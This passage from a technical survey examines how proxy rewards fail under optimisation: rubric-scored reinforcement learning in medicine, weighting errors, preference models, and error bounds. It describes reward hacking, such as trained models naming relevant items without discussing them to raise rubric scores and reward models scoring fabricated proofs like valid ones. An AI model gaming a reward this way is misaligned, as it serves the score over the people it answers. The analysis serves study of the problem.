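Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely improved them, so length alone does not explain the fall. A KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the base policy, restored most of the lost appropriateness only when it was strong enough to prevent most of the gain in coverage. Weaker penalties reduced coverage and left appropriateness below 28. A judge from a third model family ranked eleven of the models in nearly the same order, so the choice of judge made little difference to the comparison.

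Changing how the criteria were combined helped. In the grouped version, the judge gave credit for a group only if every criterion in it held. This recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, about a third, without changing the wording of the criteria. Asking the judge to read the whole list and give a single score from 1 to 10 recovered 10.7 points.

ProRubric sorts the criteria into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a short description with a *failure clause*. The clause names a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains. The method gave the highest coverage in the table but left appropriateness 17.3 points below the untrained model. A version that gave partial credit for each group reached 36.3, so all-or-nothing credit was not essential. None of the successful versions gives a criterion its own separate credit.

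These results show that the sum makes the damage worse, but most of the damage remains without it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the remaining gap to the sum across groups. That is doubtful, because a version with only one group had no sum across groups and still ended at 36.9. A missing feature seems to explain part of the gap. When the researchers added one criterion requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 under the sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 under ProRubric. Under the sum, adding this criterion helped about as much as regrouping did. The researchers leave it out of their method because it requires nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria.

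In another comparison, the researchers used no reinforcement learning and trained the model to imitate existing answers, each of which had the highest rubric score out of six. Appropriateness rose to 66.3 and coverage was about the same as ProRubric's, but accuracy on medical exam questions fell by 5.7 points. Light selection by rubric score therefore did not prevent the model from giving appropriate answers.

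### How the rule changes the incentive

The effect of grouping on the incentive follows from the derivative of the expected reward. Let pᵢ be the probability that the policy meets criterion i, wᵢ its weight and W the total weight. Under a weighted sum, the expected reward is Σ wᵢpᵢ / W, so

∂E[R]/∂pᵢ = wᵢ / W

Each criterion adds to the score at a fixed rate, regardless of how hard it is to meet or what else the answer contains. A correct decision about urgency may add no more than a reminder to drink water, which the model can learn to include with almost no effort.

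Under joint conditions, if the policy meets each criterion independently of the others,

∂E[R]/∂pᵢ = (weight of the group / W) × (product of pⱼ over the other criteria in the group)

Suppose a rubric has 20 equally weighted criteria in groups of four. In one group, the policy gives the urgent referral with probability 0.1 and meets each of three easy criteria with probability 0.9. Under the sum, raising the probability of meeting any of the four increases the expected score at a rate of 0.05. Under joint conditions, where a group scores only if all four criteria are met, the rate is 0.2 × 0.9³ = 0.146 for the referral and 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.016 for each easy criterion. The incentive to improve the referral is then nine times as strong as the incentive to improve an easy criterion.

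But if the policy meets all four criteria with a probability of only 0.1, each is rewarded at only 0.0002, so the policy has almost nothing to learn from. The single-group version of ProRubric had a related problem. All eight answers to a question got the same reward in about two thirds of cases, and this training method learns only from differences in reward.

### Testing a reward before training

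An incentive of this kind is visible before training. The researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them in ways that resemble what trained models do, and recorded how each reward changed, in points out of 100.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped, wording unchanged | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
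| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase, keeping the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

When the features are summed, an answer that loses its key advice and gains a relevant term scores higher. Grouping the features removes the reward for adding the term, and ProRubric also penalizes the needless test. But none of the rewards drops much when the key advice is deleted. Even ProRubric's drops by only 2.2 points, about twice the change from a harmless paraphrase, which may be one reason why regrouping recovered so little.

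The researchers also trained models in other domains and scored them on four general criteria of appropriateness. Under the weighted sum, the score fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The edit test partly explains these differences. Naming an item raised the reward by 2.4 points in dialogue but had no clear effect in writing or science, where most rubrics require something a response can't provide just by mentioning it, such as a derivation. Adding correct but unrequested material raised the reward by 10.8 to 22.7 points in all four domains.

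Writing tasks do not fit this explanation. Adding unrequested material raised their reward by 18.9 points, yet training improved the answers, and the researchers do not know why. The edit test can therefore find rewards that look wrong, but it does not reliably predict whether a policy will end up worse. The harm is less clear in dialogue than in medicine, because both judges that saw no rubric preferred the trained model in dialogue. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5.

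### Errors in the weights

People rarely know the right weights for a weighted sum. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) showed that for prediction this often matters little. In one study it reviews, predictions from ten equally weighted measures correlated 0.60 with the first-year grades of 90 graduate students. Weights fitted by regression and tested on fresh data reached 0.57, and human judges averaged 0.33. In a study of 861 psychiatric patients, fitted weights did better than equal weights, 0.46 against 0.34. But with few observations, errors in the fitted weights can outweigh their advantage. Dawes recommends at least 15 to 20 observations per measure for fitting weights.

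Equal weights work because different weighted sums of the same measures tend to correlate highly. If X and Y are uncorrelated and equally variable, for example, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. For this to hold, the measures must be on a common scale and not negatively correlated with each other, and the weights must have the right signs.

One of Dawes's examples also shows how a proxy can predict value well and still fail when optimised. Experimenters gave each of a set of ellipses the value ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k stood for size, eccentricity and greyness. A plain sum of the three correlated 0.97 with this value. But (1, 1, 1) and (3, 0, 0) have the same sum, although the first has a value of 3 and the second a value of 0. If i were slightly easier to raise than j and k, an optimiser maximising the sum would move towards (3, 0, 0).

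McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, argues that decisions in general differ from prediction in this way. If one option is best on every attribute, any positive weights will select it. The hard choices are among the options that remain after discarding every option that another one beats, and among these, more of one attribute usually means less of another. For two attributes with equal variances and correlation ρ, and true weights w and 1 − w, the squared correlation between true value and an equal-weight score is

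r² = (1 + ρ) / (2 × [1 − 2w(1 − w)(1 − ρ)])

When the true weights on two attributes are 0.75 and 0.25 and the attributes are uncorrelated, an equal-weight score has a correlation r of 0.89 with the true score, so r² is 80%. If the options instead lie along the quarter-circle x² + y² = 1, the correlation ρ between the attributes is about −0.93 and r² falls to 12.4%.

The loss depends only on the option chosen, so a low correlation does not by itself mean a large loss. On the quarter-circle, the best option is worth 0.79 and the one with the highest equal-weight score is worth 0.71. If the options lie on the line x + y = 1, equal weights give them all the same score, so the option chosen could be worth only 0.25 when the best is worth 0.75.

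Dawes and McClelland both discuss the Denver police department's choice of a new bullet. The parties could not agree on how to weigh stopping power against injury and the danger to bystanders, so two researchers proposed equal weights, and the city accepted the result. Dawes presents this as a success for simple addition, and the chosen bullet did beat the old one on every criterion. McClelland points out that stopping power and avoidance of injury had a correlation of −0.98, so different weights could easily have led to a different bullet. In *Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement*, Newman (1976) compared 24 car models on attributes such as fuel economy and acceleration, and three ways of setting the weights produced three different "best" cars.

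A simple model gives the exact cost of wrong weights. A household divides a fixed budget among k goods, and its utility is Σ cⱼ log xⱼ, where xⱼ is the amount of good j and cⱼ its weight. This ranks options in the same order as a weighted product. If C is the sum of the weights, the best plan spends a share cⱼ/C on each good. A shopper with estimated weights ĉⱼ that sum to Ĉ spends ĉⱼ/Ĉ instead, and the loss is

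L = Σ cⱼ log[ (cⱼ/C) / (ĉⱼ/Ĉ) ]

The loss is C times the KL divergence between the true and the estimated shares. With true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, a shopper who assumes equal weights loses 0.13, which is as bad as losing 12% of the budget. One who assumes 0.99 and 0.01 loses 0.60, equivalent to 45% of the budget. The loss grows without limit as an estimate approaches zero, because the household then gets almost none of something it needs.

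Now suppose that the logarithms of the true weights vary independently around zero with variance η², and that the logarithms of the ratios ĉⱼ/cⱼ do the same with variance σ². With many goods, the expected loss is approximately

E[L] ≈ k × e^(η²/2) × σ²/2

The factor k × e^(η²/2) is the expected total weight, so the loss per unit of weight is about σ²/2. Typical errors of 10% (σ = 0.1) reduce value as much as a 0.5% budget cut would, and errors by a factor of about 2.7 (σ = 1) reduce it as much as a 39% cut. The formula overstates the loss when there are few goods. If the true weights are equal and the errors small, for example, k − 1 should replace k.

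Someone who does not know the weights can also look for an option that does reasonably well under any weights. On the quarter-circle, the midpoint achieves at least 71% of the best attainable value whatever the true weights are. *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions* develops a general method with this kind of guarantee.

In a rubric, a criterion's written weight may also differ from its effective weight. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* that a judge model separates good answers from bad ones by a wider margin on some criteria than on others. A criterion's effective weight is its written weight times this margin. If two criteria have equal written weights but margins of 20 and 5, the first has four times the effective weight of the second.

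In one test, equalising the margins reduced the share of answer sets ranked in exactly the right order from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small margin magnifies the judge's errors. Limiting how far any single criterion could separate two answers raised the share to 77.2%.

Fan and colleagues also compared equal weights with the importance weights supplied with the benchmark. The supplied weights improved accuracy in four of ten settings and reduced it in four. Weights learned from labelled examples improved accuracy in nine, usually by less than two points. However, the correct ranking was based only on how many criteria each answer met, so this test was unlikely to reveal any advantage from weighting criteria by importance.

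## Learning the proxy from comparisons and examples

A developer who cannot write down suitable features and weights can learn a proxy from people's judgements. Most judges can say which of two answers they prefer, but few could give each answer a precise score such as 7.3, so developers usually train reward models on comparisons.

### Fitting scores to choices

Developers start by collecting pairs. Each record contains a prompt, two answers and a label for the answer that a judge preferred. They then fit a model that gives every answer a score r, usually with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

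P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Developers fit the model by adjusting it to maximize the probability it gives to the judges' choices. They hold out some pairs to check how often the preferred answer gets the higher score.

Under this formula, two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A score gap of 1 corresponds to a preference rate of 73%, and a gap of 2 to 88%. We can also use the formula to estimate gaps from preference rates. If judges prefer A to B in 75 of 100 comparisons, the odds are 3 to 1 and the best-fitting gap is log 3, or 1.10. If they prefer B to C in 60 of 100, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the gap is log 1.5, or 0.41. A's score then exceeds C's by 1.50, so even if nobody has compared A with C, the model predicts that judges will prefer A 82% of the time.

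The prediction assumes that one score per answer can account for every choice. If judges preferred A to C only 65% of the time, no three scores would fit all three rates.

If a judge chooses A over B in only three quarters of comparisons, even a perfect model will mispredict a quarter of the held-out choices between them, because its best prediction is always A. Held-out accuracy also may not predict what happens when the proxy is optimised.

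### What comparisons leave undetermined

Adding 10 to every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the zero point. If judges only compare answers to the same prompt, a different constant added to each prompt's scores also cancels out. A score of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another therefore doesn't show that the first answer is better. This ambiguity is harmless when an optimiser only chooses among answers to a single prompt.

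Adding a constant to the reward for each step can do harm when an agent's behaviour determines how long a task lasts. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) discusses an agent that loses 1 point for each step until it reaches a goal. A route of 3 steps earns −3 and a detour of 10 steps earns −10. Adding 2 to the reward for each step changes these totals to 3 and 10, and the best policy is then never to reach the goal. Comparisons between stretches of equal length cannot reveal the change, because it raises the totals for both stretches by the same amount.

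Comparisons also leave the scale unknown, unless someone knows how noisy the judges are. If the preference rate depends on β times the gap, where β is higher for more consistent judges, a rate of 75% means that β times the gap is 1.10. The gap could then be 1.10 with β = 1 or 0.55 with β = 2. Developers usually set β to 1, which makes the judges' inconsistency the unit of measurement. The ratio between two gaps doesn't depend on β, so A's lead over B in the example is still 2.7 times B's lead over C.

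If judges are perfectly consistent, the ratios are lost too. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning some amount w. A judge who compares the outcomes and makes no mistakes will rank winning above safety and safety above losing for any positive w. These comparisons therefore cannot show whether w is more than 10, which it must be for the gamble to be worth taking.

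A judge's mistakes therefore contain information about how large the differences in value are, but only if the mistakes follow the assumed formula. If judges cannot tell which of two medical answers is correct, they will split almost evenly, and the fitted difference in value will be small even when the true difference is large.

### Too little data and the wrong data

With 100 comparisons of A and B, random error alone leaves the gap of 1.10 uncertain by about 0.45 in either direction, which corresponds to preference rates between 66% and 82%. With 10,000 comparisons, the uncertainty falls to about 0.05. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons and is one limit on the gains from optimising.

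Other errors can remain no matter how many comparisons developers collect. As the data grow, the fitted scores approach those that minimize the KL divergence between real and predicted preference rates, averaged over the pairs that developers sample. Answers unlike any in those pairs have no influence on the fit. A misleading cue keeps its influence on the scores if it helps predict people's choices, and more data does not correct a wrong formula for how people choose.

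Comparison pairs usually come from a model's ordinary output, so they can miss rare answers. In Gans's example, the bad answer with the high proxy score has a probability of 0.02, so about 40 of every 1,000 pairs would include it. An answer with a probability of one in a million would probably not appear in 100,000 pairs, though a strong optimiser might still find it. Collecting more pairs from the same source helps very slowly with such rare answers, and changing what the source produces is more effective.

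Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, separate the preferences that a dataset can measure from those that its judges express. If both answers in every pair take a secular view, the labels cannot show whether people prefer secular or traditional answers. In two of the datasets they studied, PRISM and Community Alignment, people received the same instruction to start conversations about values. The answers in PRISM came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. The answers in Community Alignment came from one model, prompted to give four answers with diverse values, and differed more in content. A developer can check how the answers differ before paying anyone to label the pairs.

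**Misleading cues** such as answer length can also remain in the proxy however much data is used. Suppose the longer of two answers is correct 70% of the time and judges always choose the correct one. A model that can detect length but not correctness will score the longer answer higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. More comparisons would only make this estimate more precise, and an optimiser could then gain the 0.85 by adding words. If the model can detect both properties, more data can separate their effects, provided that some pairs contain a short correct answer and a long wrong one.

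*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model as a lossy compression of what people want. Different behaviours, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can get the same score, while the model still retains cues such as length and formatting.

In the Community Alignment dataset, Movva and colleagues found that emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's predicted chance of being preferred by 34 percentage points, after controlling for length. The topic was irrelevant to most of the prompts where it came up. This probably explains the penalty better than hostility to the environment does, since three quarters of the judges placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these comparisons could learn to penalise the topic even where it is relevant.

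In other cases the model learns the judges' preferences correctly, but those preferences differ from the target. On LMArena, a public site where users vote between two chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered the chance of winning by 31 points, and the winning answer was often unsafe. A reward model trained on these votes chose the safe answer in only 8.9% of test cases, compared with 25% for random guessing. More votes from the same users would have reinforced the preference against refusals. When Movva and colleagues instead reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs that showed this preference most strongly, the figure rose to 46.2% with no clear loss elsewhere.

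### Wrong models of how people choose

In tasks with several steps, people often compare *segments*, short stretches of an agent's behaviour. Most methods assume that people prefer the segment with the higher *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within it. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret instead, meaning how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results,

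regret = V*(start) − [sum of rewards + V*(end)]

where V* is the total reward that the best policy would collect from a state onwards.

Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step and is 6 steps from its goal, so V* is −6. If it takes two steps towards the goal, it loses 2 points and V* rises to −4, so the regret is −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0. If it takes two steps away, it also loses 2 points but V* falls to −8, so the regret is 4. The partial returns are equal, so the usual model predicts an even split between the two segments. With regrets in place of partial returns, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts a 98% preference for the segment that approaches the goal.

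To test the two models, the researchers taught people to guide a delivery van around a grid. The van earned $50 for reaching its destination, lost $50 for hitting a sheep and lost smaller amounts along the way. The participants then compared pairs of segments. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 preferences from 50 people remained.

On held-out choices, the average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the actual choice) was 0.62 for the partial return model and 0.57 for the regret model, compared with 0.69 for always predicting 50%. The two models therefore typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 54% and 57%, respectively. The regret model predicted people's choices better than the partial return model, but only modestly better than chance.

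When the researchers learned rewards from these preferences, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often with training sets of about 90 preferences or fewer. With about 180 or more, both models always produced near-optimal policies, although the regret model usually performed slightly better. In 100 simulated delivery tasks, each model learned from choices it had generated itself, and the regret model again performed better with every amount of data.

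In the human experiment, more data offset most of the harm from the wrong assumption, but the kind of data mattered too. The researchers had collected a second batch of pairs solely to help the partial-return model. Without that batch, the model's policies did worse than acting at random.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) helps explain why the usual assumption, that people judge by partial return, often works. It shows that if people actually judge by regret, the "reward" learned under this assumption is an estimate of each action's negative regret. If the estimates are exact, the best action in any state scores zero and every other action scores below zero, so an agent that maximises the sum of these scores still behaves optimally.

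Estimation errors may give the best action in some states a score above zero. If the scores around a loop add up to a positive number, an agent can earn more by circling than by finishing the task. The constant that comparisons leave undetermined can cause the same failure. The mistaken method was found to work in tasks of varying length only with an uncommon change to how the data are gathered.

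An algorithm can also be wrong about which options a person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she never noticed the cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging and high prices.

Repetition makes this worse. Suppose the robot initially considers it equally likely that the shopper values the flashy packet 1 point more or 1 point less than the cheap one. If it assumes that she saw both packets, each purchase of the flashy packet multiplies the odds that she values it more by e, about 2.7. After ten purchases, the odds are about 22,000 to 1. If the robot knew that she had seen only one packet, the purchases would leave the odds unchanged.

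Freedman and colleagues ran simulations in four grids containing lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route available to her, and a robot inferred her reward while assuming she had a different set of routes to choose from. They tested 24 combinations for each kind of mismatch between the two sets and measured regret, the reward lost compared with a robot that assumed the correct set.

| Could the person show the best route? | The robot's assumed set | Mean regret |
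|---|---|---|
| Yes | Part of the person's set | 0.04 |
| Yes | All of the person's set and more | −0.04 |
| Yes | Overlaps, but neither contains the other | −0.001 |
| No | All of the person's set and more | 0.23 |
| No | Overlaps, but neither contains the other | 2.06 |

The median was zero in every row, and a few very bad cases produced the high average in the last row. In the worst cases, the person's route was the worst of all the routes the robot assumed she could have taken, so the robot inferred the opposite of what she wanted: long routes through lava.

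The first two rows cancel exactly because swapping the person's set of options with the robot's turns one kind of error into the other, while the person still shows the same route. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a set that is too large rather than too small. That should avoid many of the worst cases, but it would not help in the peanut example, where the robot's mistake is assuming too many options. Pairwise comparisons reduce the problem by showing the judge both options, although a judge who skims a long answer has not considered all of it.

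### Compressing judgements into a few principles

A reward model's scores do not come with reasons, so researchers have tried to express the same judgements as a short list of principles that people can read and edit. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to propose principles that would explain the choice in each labelled pair, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar principles, keeps one from each group and tests how often each agrees with the labels. In most of the experiments it kept the best five. A language model then judges new pairs using this list as its instructions.

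The main test used AlpacaEval, a set of answer pairs, each judged by four people. Given principles derived from 65 pairs, GPT-4o agreed with the majority on 68.5% of 65 new pairs, compared with 72.6% without principles. The principles therefore made it slightly worse at predicting ordinary preferences, which it already shared. When the researchers reversed all the labels, GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels on 66.4% of pairs with principles derived from the reversed data and 26.9% without, which shows that the principles conveyed information about the judgements.

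Compression loses the finer distinctions between cases, and Findeis and colleagues add that several different lists of principles may fit the choices equally well. A principle can also predict choices without being the reason for them. For example, in a large sample of LMArena votes, preferring the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57% of the choices to which it applied. Few voters would give that as their reason, but a reward model could learn that preference from the same data.

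Longer lists can do better on some tests. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) extracted about 60 criteria in five groups from only 70 pairs. Their method revises each criterion until it leads to the right choice on the pair it came from, then selects a set with little overlap. With these criteria, an 8-billion-parameter judge model scored 80.9% on RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models. A specialised reward model trained on 26 million pairs scored 78.2%.

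Xie and colleagues conclude that the information in preference data is highly compressible. However, the same judge scored about 74.4% without any criteria, so the 70 pairs added only 6.5 percentage points. The model already had most of its ability to judge, which it had learned from far more than 70 examples.

How much a list of principles explains depends on how it is applied. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) tested lists of 30 principles on three datasets with six language models. A model that read the whole list reproduced 64.5% of held-out choices. A majority vote, in which each principle counted equally, reproduced 60.7%, and the two methods made the same choice on only 73% of pairs. A plain list does not specify which principle takes priority when two conflict, so the model reading it has to decide and may draw on its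 own preferences.

Rewriting vague principles and discarding weak ones raised the majority vote's score to 64.6%, close to the 65.5% a judge model scored with the improved list. Agreement between the two methods rose to 78%. But different models still interpreted the same principle differently. When two models both classed a principle as relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 73% of the time, compared with about 81% for repeated runs of the same model.

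Movva and colleagues combine the principles with a regression instead of a judge model. They convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtract one answer's list from the other's, and train a network to describe the difference with 32 features, about four of which are active for any pair. A language model names the features, and the regression estimates how much each one affects the choice.

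The features' predictions had an average AUC of 0.672 over seven datasets, compared with 0.766 for a conventional reward model. An AUC of 0.5 means random guessing, and 1 means perfect ranking. The readable features thus kept about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance. When judges gave written reasons, at least one active feature matched the explanation in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

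*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for the choices of an AI judge. Methods that used the judge's choices to shape their features beat chance by more than twice the margin of the best method that did not, but a different method produced the most readable features. The approach in *From Weights to Words* (2026) assumes that a few factors drive most everyday choices. The results of Movva and colleagues only partly support this assumption, since their features miss a third of the predictable signal.

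Before the analysis, Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly because the numerical representation of an answer was unlikely to record whether it was correct. A proxy made only of their features could reward the tone and format that people like, whether or not the answer is true.

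## How far an error in the proxy can lower the result

Omitted features, a poor combination rule and misleading comparisons all give some options the wrong score. The possible loss of value depends on how large the errors are and which options they affect.

Suppose the proxy p is never wrong by more than e. That is, |p(x) − u(x)| ≤ e for every feasible option x, where u is the target. Choosing the option with the highest proxy score then loses at most 2e. If b is the best option and s* is the one the proxy picks,

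u(s*) ≥ p(s*) − e ≥ p(b) − e ≥ u(b) − 2e

The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because s* scores at least as high as b on the proxy. The loss can reach 2e if the proxy overrates s* by e and underrates b by e. With e = 0.1, options worth 0.6 and 0.8 could both score 0.7, and someone relying on the proxy might pick the worse one.

The most that a proxy's choice can lose depends only on how much the proxy overrates the option it picks and how much it underrates the best one. In Gans's example, the reward model picks answer C, which it overrates by 0.24, over the best answer, A, which it underrates by 0.28. The loss therefore cannot exceed 0.52, and the actual loss in ideal value is 0.5.

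### Decisions in sequence

An agent that makes many decisions in a row often chooses by estimating how good the next state will be. Reinforcement learning usually gives later rewards less weight through a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, so a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. As before, V*(s) is the best policy's total reward from state s, now discounted. Suppose the agent's estimate of it is off by at most ε in every state. At each step, the agent takes the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and γ times the estimated value of the next state. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved that

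loss from any state ≤ 2γε / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 2 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.01 = 19.8, nearly 200 times the error in the estimate. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, values can range from 0 to 100. An error of a thousandth of this range could therefore lower the result by about a fifth of the range.

The errors compound because the agent uses the same faulty estimate for every choice. By the same argument as before, a single choice can lose at most 2γε, where the factor γ appears because the estimate is of a state one step away. The agent then chooses again from the state it reaches. If L is the largest loss from any state, then L ≤ 2γε + γL, which rearranges to the bound L ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ).

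The worst case can occur. For example, an agent in one room might be able to stay, with a reward of −0.198 per step, or leave, with a reward of 0, for a second room where nothing more happens. Both rooms have a true value of 0, since the best policy is to leave at once. If the agent estimates the first room's value at 0.1 and the second's at −0.1, and the discount factor is 0.99, staying looks as good as leaving, because −0.198 + 0.99 × 0.1 and 0.99 × (−0.1) both equal −0.099. An agent that always breaks the tie by staying receives −0.198 at every step, for a total discounted loss of 19.8.

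Errors in the reward add up in the same way, even if the agent plans perfectly. If a proxy reward is wrong by at most α at each step, any policy's total discounted reward is off by at most α/(1 − γ). By the basic bound, the best policy under the proxy therefore loses at most 2α/(1 − γ), which is 20 for α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99.

Calculating ε requires knowing V*, but Singh and Yee describe a way to bound it without V*. The agent updates its estimates once by looking one step ahead, and δ is the largest change in any state's estimate. Then ε is at most δ/(1 − γ), so guaranteeing an ε of at most 0.1 at γ = 0.99 requires that no estimate change by more than 0.001. The update uses the rewards as given, so it can reveal poor planning but not a reward that differs from what people want.

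Singh and Yee also warn that a small loss in discounted reward can mean complete failure at the task. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away is worth about 0.001 now, so an agent that never reaches its goal loses almost nothing by this measure.

### When only the average error is small

These bounds require a limit on the error for every option. Tests of a proxy usually measure its average error on ordinary outputs, which is much weaker evidence. Suppose a proxy overrates one option by 10 and is exactly right about the rest, and the base policy picks that option with probability 0.001. The average error under the base policy is only 0.01, but an optimiser that always picks this option could lose 10.

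An average error does give a guarantee if the optimised policy stays close enough to the base policy. Let K be the largest ratio π(x)/π₀(x) between an option's new probability and its old one. Then

Σ π(x) |p(x) − u(x)| ≤ K × Σ π₀(x) |p(x) − u(x)|

because no option's error gets more than K times its former weight. If the average error under the base policy is ē, the average error under the new policy is at most Kē. The average target value must therefore have risen if the average proxy score rose by more than (K + 1)ē, where the extra ē allows for error in the base policy's own score.

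For best-of-n, K is at most n, because the method can select an option only if it appears among the n draws, and the probability of this is at most n times its probability in a single draw. If ē = 0.01, the average error after selection is at most 0.1 for n = 10 and at most 10 for n = 1,000.

The overrated option above comes close to these limits if it has the highest proxy score. Best-of-10 picks it about 1% of the time, for an average error of 0.10. Best-of-100 picks it 9.5% of the time, for an average error of 0.95, and best-of-1,000 picks it 63% of the time, for an average error of 6.3.

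In other cases the bound is very loose. In Gans's example, the average error under the base policy is 0.20, and best-of-4 raises the proxy score by 0.06. The bound therefore limits the fall in true quality to 5 × 0.20 − 0.06 = 0.94, but true quality actually rises by 0.10.

A policy can have a small KL divergence from the base policy and still have a large K, because KL averages the logarithm of the ratio over all outputs. A policy that raises the overrated option's probability from 0.001 to 0.1, and scales down all the others equally, has a K of 100 but a KL divergence of only 0.37 nats. Its average error is 1, a hundred times that of the base policy. This matters most when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not rare enough to ignore. A related bound replaces the average error with the correlation between proxy and target under the base policy.

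### Searching deeper with a faulty evaluation

A program can also optimise harder by looking further ahead. A chess program cannot usually search to the end of the game, so it scores the positions several moves ahead with an *evaluation function*, a proxy for who would win under perfect play. It then works backwards with *minimax*, assuming that one player always chooses the move with the highest score and the opponent the move with the lowest. One would expect a deeper search to lead to better moves, since it examines more of the game.

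Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, showed that searching deeper can lead to worse decisions, an effect known as *game-tree pathology*. He studied a game devised by Judea Pearl. Each square of a board contains a 1 with probability 0.382 and otherwise a 0. Two players take turns cutting the board in half, one vertically and the other horizontally, and discarding one half. When one square is left, the player who moved last wins if it contains a 1. The evaluation function counts the 1s remaining on the board.

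Nau calculated how often a program picks the winning move when one move wins and the other loses. With 15 moves to go, it was right 58.8% of the time when it looked one move ahead and 50.1% when it looked 13 moves ahead, barely better than chance. Only a search that came within one move of the end was always right. The deeper searches chose worse moves even though they used scores from later in the game, when the evaluation function is much more accurate.

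Looking a move ahead can make an error more likely. Suppose, as a simplified case, that an evaluation labels each position a win or a loss for one player, and each label is wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the others. If it is that player's turn and both available moves lose, the program will wrongly judge the position a win if it mislabels the result of either move. The probability of this is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, almost double the error without looking ahead. If both moves win, the program has to mislabel both results to get the position wrong, so the probability falls to 0.01. When it is the opponent's turn, the probability is 0.19 if both moves win for the player and 0.01 if both lose.

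Which effect dominates depends on how similar neighbouring positions are. If every position in part of the game is a loss, an error rate of 10% rises to 19% after one move of lookahead, then falls to 3.6% (0.19²) after two. If every position is a win, it falls to 2% after two moves. In Pearl's game, the outcomes after two alternative moves are independent, so wins and losses are often neighbours. The error rate then rises at first, from 10% to about 14% after two moves.

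Nau tested this explanation by changing how the squares get their values while keeping the moves and the evaluation function the same. In his *incremental games*, each possible move adds or subtracts one point at random, and a square contains a 1 if the moves leading to it have a positive total. Positions that share most of their history therefore have similar strengths. In simulations with 14 moves to go, the program was right 87.7% of the time when it looked one move ahead and 98.1% when it looked 12 moves ahead. Chess positions also tend to change gradually, which Nau suggests is one reason chess programs benefit from deeper search.

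Other features of real games may help too. In *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, Abramson (2013) found that deeper search made a game-playing program play worse when its evaluation function recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when the function recognised them at various levels. A program that detects a forced win early has some scores that are certainly correct. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) found that the pathology also disappears in a model where positions have real-number values and the evaluation's errors have a suitable form.

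Zuckerman and colleagues observe that in popular games such as chess and checkers, programs that searched deeper have almost always played better. Deeper search can still lead to worse decisions in some parts of a game. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) reports such cases in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle. In *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, Zuckerman and colleagues (2018) argue that every game that both players can win should have some such parts. Their program detects these parts and searches less deeply there, which improved its decisions in kalah when the effect was strong.

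### Why raw differences between rewards mislead

The bounds above assume that the size of the error is known. For reward functions, subtracting the proxy from the ideal is a poor way to measure it, because very different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes no decision but makes the difference very large. Conversely, a reward function that is close to zero everywhere differs very little from its negative, although the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

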